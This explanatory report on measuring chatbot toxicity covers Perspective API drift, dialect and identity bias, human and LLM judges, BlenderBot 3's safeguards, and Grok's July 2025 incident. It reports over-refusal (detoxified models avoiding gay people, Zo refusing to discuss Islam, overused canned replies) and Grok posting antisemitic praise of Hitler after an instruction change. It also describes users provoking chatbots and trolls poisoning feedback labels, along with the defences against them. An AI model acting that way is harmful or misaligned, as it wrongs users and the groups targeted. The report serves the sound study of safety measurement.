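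Comparisons within one study are more reliable, provided that the researchers scored all the texts at about the same time. DExperts probably did reduce toxicity more than GeDi. But a toxicity figure from 2020 and one from 2025 may differ only because Perspective API changed, and Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring old texts before comparing them with new ones.

From January 2027 nobody will be able to follow that advice. To prepare, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the scores of 5.9 million texts, each with the date of the query. Researchers can use the archive to study Perspective's errors or to see how a new classifier differs from it. They can't use it to score a new chatbot's replies, so they won't be able to compare new chatbots with the old benchmark results on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw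 to release the models and the labelling guidelines, which would solve much of the problem.

### When people check the scores

Perspective would have another weakness even if it never changed, and this weakness appears as models become less toxic. Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on C4 and tried three ways of making it safer. The first removed web pages with high Perspective scores before training, and its strictest version kept only 22% of the pages. The second generated up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to pick a safe one. The third, PPLM, steered the model's activations.

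At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations from each version. The table gives the share of openings for which Perspective classified at least one of 25 continuations as toxic, and the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

| Version | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
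| Unchanged | 87% | 44% | 0.49 |
| Strictly filtered training data | 41% | 17% | 0.30 |
| Filtered output | 31% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 8% | 1% | 0.49 |

The methods lowered the average toxicity ratings from both Perspective and the human raters. But Perspective became much worse at identifying which of the remaining continuations were toxic. With both filters in place, the correlation between its scores and the human ratings was only 0.17. The version in the last row is an exception, but only three of its continuations scored above 0.75, so it provides little evidence about high scores.

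The problem was with high scores. After strong detoxification, people considered most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 harmless. For toxic openings, the correlation between scores and human ratings within that range fell from 0.65 for the unchanged model to 0.13 for the model trained on strictly filtered data. Part of this follows from the formula above, since false alarms make up a larger share of flagged texts as real toxicity gets rarer.

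Many of the false alarms concerned particular groups of people. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unchanged model's flagged continuations and in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear. Welbl and colleagues therefore doubted that lowering the automatic scores further would make a model less toxic to people; it might only stop the model from mentioning gay people.

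### Dialect and identity

Toxicity classifiers also make more mistakes with some dialects than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators of several widely used datasets had disproportionately labelled tweets with features of African American English as toxic. Classifiers trained on these datasets learned the association and were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect or its author's likely race. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in five sets of Twitter data.

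Welbl and colleagues report a similar gap for Perspective, which scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, against 15.4% of tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. The two groups of tweets also differed in content, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gap is error.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) used better-matched texts, pairing tweets in African American English with versions that people had rewritten in mainstream English. It removed the toxic ones and measured how well GPT-2 predicted each version before and after detoxification. (The first author is Albert Xu, not Jing Xu, who led the BlenderBot safety study.)

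Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English. Detoxification widened the gap, and at a strong setting of GeDi the perplexity was almost 400 times as high. PPLM also raised perplexity by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", compared with 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English.

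Perplexity can exaggerate such effects, because a model that avoids a few common words will be bad at predicting any text that contains them. But crowdworkers also noticed a difference when they compared continuations from GPT-2 and the detoxified versions, for 50 openings in each dialect. The detoxified versions did worse on openings in African American English, especially at staying on topic. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for topic only half as often on these openings as on those in mainstream English.

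Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled data. Annotators who don't know the dialect misjudge it, and much real abuse mentions the minorities it targets, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and the groups' names as signs of toxicity. Users may then have to change how they speak to be understood. Chatbots may also avoid discussing some groups. Microsoft's Zo, for example, would talk about Christianity but not about Islam.

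Welbl and colleagues confirmed that filtering the training data harmed predictions of African American English more than those of mainstream English. Perspective rated the strictly filtered model's text as toxic for 22% of openings in African American English and 14% of openings in mainstream English. Human raters found no clear difference between the two, so some of the apparent extra toxicity came from Perspective's scoring.

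Current chatbots are trained more with reward models than with toxicity classifiers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on picking the better of two replies, first in mainstream English and then in a rule-based translation into African American English. Accuracy was four percentage points lower on the translations on average, and the drop was significant for 12 models. When someone asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the translation it scored the reply that gave away the PIN higher.

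All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions, but the translations may partly explain this, since speakers of the dialect had rated such texts only moderately natural. When the texts were originally written by people in African American English and then translated into mainstream English, nine models scored the African American version significantly higher and six the mainstream one. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence of a problem than the higher scores for mainstream English, although awkward translation could explain some of the fall too.

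### A hundred opinions on one conversation

Human judgement is the usual remedy for bad automatic scores, but people disagree about what is unsafe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) measured this disagreement on 350 conversations from the collection in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA. In the United States, 123 people rated every conversation. Removing careless raters left 104 opinions on each, whereas most studies collect three to five.

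Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. A safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five more experts had checked the label. The majority of raters disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), only the experts considered the conversation unsafe.

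This may mean that experts recognise risks other people overlook, or that they apply company policy more strictly. A majority vote also hides minority opinions, so a reply that 45 of 104 people find unsafe counts as safe.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues used these ratings and those of 990 other conversations to examine who disagreed (*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, 2023). In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters. Each of these two groups had about 25 people, so the margin of error on the 34-point difference is roughly 27 points. The researchers had also picked this conversation as an illustration.

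It still shows how much a small panel's verdict can depend on who is on it. Three raters chosen at random from the 104 would have voted the reply unsafe about 63% of the time. The figure would have been about 78% for three of the Black raters and about 30% for three of the White raters. Xu and colleagues used three judges for each reply in their adversarial test.

Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender alone predicted the ratings well, but the two combined did. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem. Age had a strong effect, but the paper contradicts itself on the direction. According to the text, older people gave fewer safe ratings, but according to the chart's caption, they gave fewer unsafe ones. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous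 raters, so Homan and colleagues provide better evidence that background affects ratings than of how any one group will rate conversations.

### What replaces Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues examined the alternatives and found none with both a stable, citable version and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, covers seven languages. It was trained on data that Jigsaw had released for three public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without renaming it, which would repeat the problem with Perspective. Guard models such as Llama Guard accept a written definition of unsafe content, but each study can then use a different one.

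They recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open models that researchers can download and keep. They also want the score to reflect how many people would object to a text, rather than the model's confidence. The chatbot's answer about the lynching tree would then score about 0.59.

Many researchers now use a general language model to judge safety. It can read the whole conversation and follow a detailed definition, which Perspective could not. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that these judges agreed with people only 62% to 71% of the time, and that every judge tested was below 60% on self-harm. Wordiness and apologies could also sway the verdicts, which matters when the chatbot under test has learned to apologise.

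In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether six LLM judges gave the same verdict on a reply when it appeared in another language. They used 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, and 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects, with translations into five languages.

Google's Gemma 3 gave the same safety verdict across languages about 99% of the time on the first group and 95% on the second. But it called almost every reply in the first group safe, so its verdicts would often have matched by chance alone. After correction for chance, its consistency was 0.29 on the first group and 0.75 on the second, where 1 is perfect. The researchers acknowledge that such corrections can be too harsh when one answer dominates. Still, the judges also disagreed with each other, and Claude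 Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give it. All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

A researcher who wants to use a judge can first test whether it is good enough for the task. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose replacing one of three human labels on each item with the model's label and seeing whether agreement falls. If R_h is the agreement among the three people and R_m the agreement after the replacement, the model passes when the data show with 95% confidence that

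R_m + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > R_h

The second term allows a small loss, which is larger for tasks that people disagree on more. If human agreement is 0.50, for example, the mixed panel's agreement has to be above 0.45. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations, or 47.3% when each used the instructions that suited it best. A model can pass even if its labels differ from those of a smaller group of raters, because the test draws its human labels from the whole pool. The researchers therefore suggest running the test separately for each group when the labels record which group each rater belongs to.

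Telling a model judge which group's views to predict helps a little. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of image generators, the correlation between a model's ratings and those of particular groups was 0.024 when the model was told nothing about the group and about 0.23 when it was. Adding examples of the group's own ratings made no clear difference.

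## BlenderBot 3 and Grok in public use

Laboratory tests use conversations that researchers have chosen or paid for, so they can't show how many of a chatbot's users will provoke it or how often it will offend the rest. Better evidence comes from two chatbots that have talked to the public on a large scale. One is Meta's BlenderBot 3, and the other is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

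### The safeguards around BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on August 5, 2022. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters and can search the internet and remember facts about the user. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety system that Meta built largely from the 2020 recipes. It again had two stages and used non sequiturs, and it also checked messages against a list of offensive words.

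Meta dropped baked-in safety, which BlenderBot 2 had used, because its tests indicated that a separate classifier was safer and kept the chatbot engaging. It also added several measures:

- Fine-tuning on SaFeRDialogues, so that BlenderBot 3 would respond politely to criticism.
- Separate checks for self-harm and for medical subjects such as covid, with prepared messages for each.
- Buttons for liking or disliking a reply. A user who disliked one could give a reason, such as "rude", and BlenderBot 3 then apologised.
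- Terms of use in which people acknowledged that the chatbot might say offensive things and promised not to provoke it deliberately.

Meta AI's public announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), also presents the Director method as part of the system, but according to Shuster and colleagues, the released version did not use it yet.

Without its safety layer, the largest BlenderBot 3 was less offensive than the original BlenderBot in friendly conversation, but more offensive when the other speaker was hostile in ways that are hard to detect. In friendly conversation, automatic tools flagged 1.1% of its replies and 2.8% of the original's. In hostile conversation, they flagged 27.8% of its replies and 16.1% of the original's.

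### Offensive replies that nobody reported

Within days of BlenderBot 3's release, Fortune (2022) reported that the chatbot had shown signs of antisemitism and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful to see" but argued that researchers need public trials to build robust chatbots. She added that users had flagged only 0.11% of 260,000 replies as inappropriate.

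Shuster and colleagues report that 0.16% of the largest version's replies were flagged, compared with 0.04% for a small version with 3 billion parameters. Those rates come from about 15 and 6 flagged replies, so they are weak evidence of which version was safer.

A later study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), suggests that all of these figures are far too low. It analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months and counted a conversation as adversarial if a classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations met that threshold. Crowdworkers then judged a sample of messages from both the users and the chatbot.

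| Conversations | Replies flagged by users | Replies judged inappropriate | Users' messages judged inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10% | 1.1% | 10.3% |
| Standard | 0.10% | 0.59% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial | 0.10% | 2.4% | 23.0% |

Crowdworkers found about eleven times as many inappropriate replies as users had flagged. At that rate, BlenderBot 3 sent roughly 30,000 inappropriate replies in the period. Most users never pressed a feedback button, and people who try to provoke a chatbot have little reason to flag the replies they wanted. BlenderBot 3 gave four times as many inappropriate replies in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, yet users flagged almost exactly the same share in both.

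The flags that users did raise were also unreliable, since crowdworkers judged 46% of the replies flagged as inappropriate to be good. A low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

All of these replies had got past the safety layer. Its classifier had an F1 of only 51.4 on the BlenderBot 3 conversations, compared with 80.5 on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. That comparison is harsh, because the only unsafe replies in the data were ones the classifier had already missed. A new classifier trained on the conversations scored 98.4 on them, but its F1 on the adversarial messages of 2019 was 78.7, down from 86.2.

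Meta also used the conversations to fix a problem with baked-in safety. Xu and colleagues first trained the small BlenderBot 3 to answer unsafe messages with a single canned reply. This raised the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from about 60% to 99.4%. But the chatbot used the canned reply far too often, and the share of its replies that a reward model rated as good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%.

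Varying the canned reply and mentioning the sensitive topic in it brought the share of good replies back to 87.7%. The researchers then added examples of harmless conversations where the canned reply was wrong, and trained the chatbot to be less likely to use it in them. The share of good replies returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies were still safe. The 2020 version had no such examples showing it when not to change the subject. These are automatic scores, though, and a canned reply is almost certain to count as safe.

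### Helpers and trolls

Meta wanted BlenderBot 3 to learn from its users, as Tay had done with disastrous results. Meta planned to retrain it on large batches of feedback instead of letting it learn during conversations, so there was time to remove bad data first. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested how to do this.

The researchers simulated the users so that they would know which ones were trolls. Each simulated user labelled about ten messages from the 2019 collection as safe or unsafe. Helpers always gave the right label, while ordinary trolls gave the wrong one 80% of the time. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 with correct labels. Its error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls.

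To find the bad labels, the researchers split the training data into parts. They trained a classifier on all but one part, used it to predict the labels in the part left out, and repeated this for every part. A label that disagrees with the prediction is suspicious. The simplest defence removes each suspicious message. Another removes everything from a user with too many suspicious labels, and a combined method removes the worst users entirely and then the suspicious messages of everyone else. A softer method gives each message a trust score:

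score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. A label therefore scores higher if the classifier tends to agree with the user's other labels. As an invented example, suppose f is 0.6 and α is 0.5. If g is 0.9, the score is 0.75. If g is 0.3, the score is 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove the message.

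The table gives the classifier's error rate after each defence. "Gaslight" trolls write messages that are hard to recognise as unsafe, and always label them safe.

| Defence | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
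| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the methods that used both the message and the user's record worked best. Removing whole users was less effective because even a troll gives some correct labels, which are useful when there are only 200.

All four defences did more harm than good against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages to offset the trolls' labels. They consider this kind of attack realistic, and an organised group could easily attempt it.

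The researchers also tested the trust score on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. The score identified low-quality messages more accurately than judging each message alone did.

Removing unreliable users seems to have improved the finished system only modestly. When Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 likes and dislikes from users, it was 80.7% accurate, and removing the unreliable users raised that to 82.0%. Training instead on a smaller set of 22,928 careful judgements from crowdworkers gave 88.8%.

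### Grok in July 2025

BlenderBot 3 failed in one conversation at a time. Grok's best-known failure affected many conversations at once, and it began with a change to the chatbot's instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

- *July 7.* At about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI updated the software that passes posts to Grok. The update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions.
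- *July 8.* Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In some cases nobody had prompted it to. xAI suspended its replies that evening, after the update had been live for 16 hours.
- *July 9.* Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".
- *July 11.* xAI apologised and published an explanation.

xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible, and they identified three. One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging replies ahead of its "core values" and follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

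Musk put more of the blame on users, much as Microsoft did after Tay. His explanation doesn't account for the unprompted replies or for why the trouble started just after the update. xAI's explanation fits the timing better, but it is a company's account of its own mistake, and an outsider would need the old instructions and the model from that week to check it.

If xAI is right, a few lines of text were enough to override much of what Grok had learned in training. The "hostile" control token had a similar effect in the laboratory. The instruction to reflect a post's tone also encouraged chatbots' tendency to copy the conversation. Shallow safety training would do little to prevent this, since nothing prompted Grok to begin with a refusal.

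Instructions can fail like any other safety measure. xAI could remove the faulty lines within days, whereas retraining a model takes much longer, but a faulty change also reaches every user immediately. In response, xAI restructured the system and published Grok's new instructions on GitHub, where outsiders can spot a worrying line but can't predict its effect.

### 366 replies in seven months

In *@GROKSET* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues examined a much longer period that includes the July incident. They collected 182,707 public threads from March to early October 2025, with almost 1.1 million posts by users and Grok. People often asked Grok to settle arguments about elections, wars and vaccines, so many of its replies appeared in heated threads.

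The researchers screened Grok's replies with Detoxify, the open classifier built on Jigsaw's data. It flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%. Of these, 150 were obscene, 63 were insults, 36 were sexually explicit and 117 were toxic in some other way.

Three people then read all 366 replies to see what had led to them. Few were unprompted. In one common pattern, the user had asked Grok to play a character. For example, one user asked it to translate a post about deadly floods in Nepal into English, with swear words, in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg. In the other, Grok copied the tone of a crude user. One person swore at it while asking why a dead animal's feet twitched in boiling water, and Grok explained the effect of heat on muscle proteins, swearing repeatedly. Both replies contain vulgar language but no attacks on anyone.

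When users provoked Grok without asking it to adopt a persona, it usually deflected with a joke. For example, when asked whether an AI can drink, it replied that it has no body but could simulate a hangover.

Detoxify found no threats and no attacks on people's identity, even though the study period includes the day on which Grok praised Hitler. There are several likely reasons:

- X may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers could collect them. Migliarini and colleagues therefore call their rate a conservative lower bound.
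- They had halved their sampling in July, to about 150 conversations every six hours. At that rate, the 16 hours of the incident would have supplied only about 400.
- Each flagged reply received a single label, and the program checked for obscenity, threats and insults before it checked for attacks on identity. An antisemitic reply full of swear words would have counted as obscene.
- Detoxify may give a low score to praise for Hitler in polite language, a weakness it shares with other automatic classifiers.

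The classifier probably also flagged some harmless replies among the 366, so the rate is not necessarily a lower bound for everything Detoxify measures. It is still a lower bound for serious failures that X deleted.

### A low average and a very bad day

Even a perfect count could have produced a low average, because the incident was so short. Sixteen hours is about 0.3% of the seven months. Suppose that 0.06% of Grok's replies were toxic in normal times and 10% were toxic during the incident. If Grok wrote equally often throughout, the average would be

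0.997 × 0.06% + 0.003 × 10% = 0.09%

The two rates are invented, but they show that the average could be 0.09% even if one reply in ten was toxic on a particular day. To detect such a day, researchers would need to report rates by day or hour and sample more heavily when something seems wrong.

An average also gives every failure the same weight, so a swear word in a requested joke counts as much as a call for violence. It doesn't account for how many people read a reply, which matters more on a public network than in BlenderBot 3's private chats.

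The 0.09% for Grok and the 0.10% for BlenderBot 3 are not comparable, because the first is the share of replies that a classifier flagged and the second is the share that users reported. Human judges found a much higher rate for BlenderBot 3, and nobody asked judges to rate a random sample of Grok's replies in the same way.

### How often people insult chatbots now

Most of Grok's flagged replies followed something the user had done, so the risk depends partly on how people treat chatbots. The company Searchable studied messages that people in the United States sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the number of messages at 8 million. A Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, gives the main results:

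- About a third of users had sworn at a chatbot or insulted it.
- 52% of the abusive messages came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request.
- 8% came after it had refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user.
- Chatbots solved the user's problem in 24% of cases with insults and 35% of cases without them.

The one-third figure is a share of users, not of messages, so someone who swore once in a year counts as much as someone who swore every day. It therefore can't be compared with the 10.3% of messages to BlenderBot 3 that crowdworkers found inappropriate. The kind of abuse has probably changed too. Many people visited BlenderBot 3 to see what they could make it say, while people who use an assistant for work are more likely to swear because it has made a mistake.

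Chatbots refuse only a small share of requests, so the 8% figure doesn't show that refusals and moralising cause little anger. A refusal may still be more likely than an ordinary reply to provoke an insult, but checking this would require knowing how often each kind of reply occurs.

The difference in success rates doesn't show that politeness gets better answers, either. People are more likely to lose their temper over a difficult problem that the chatbot has already failed to solve, and the chatbot would solve fewer of these problems however politely people asked.

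Developers have also begun to set rules for users. Anthropic's new usage policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026, forbids sustained and needless abuse or cruelty towards Claude. An occasional outburst over a wrong answer would probably not break the rule, because it depends on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single message, like the trust score of Ju and colleagues.
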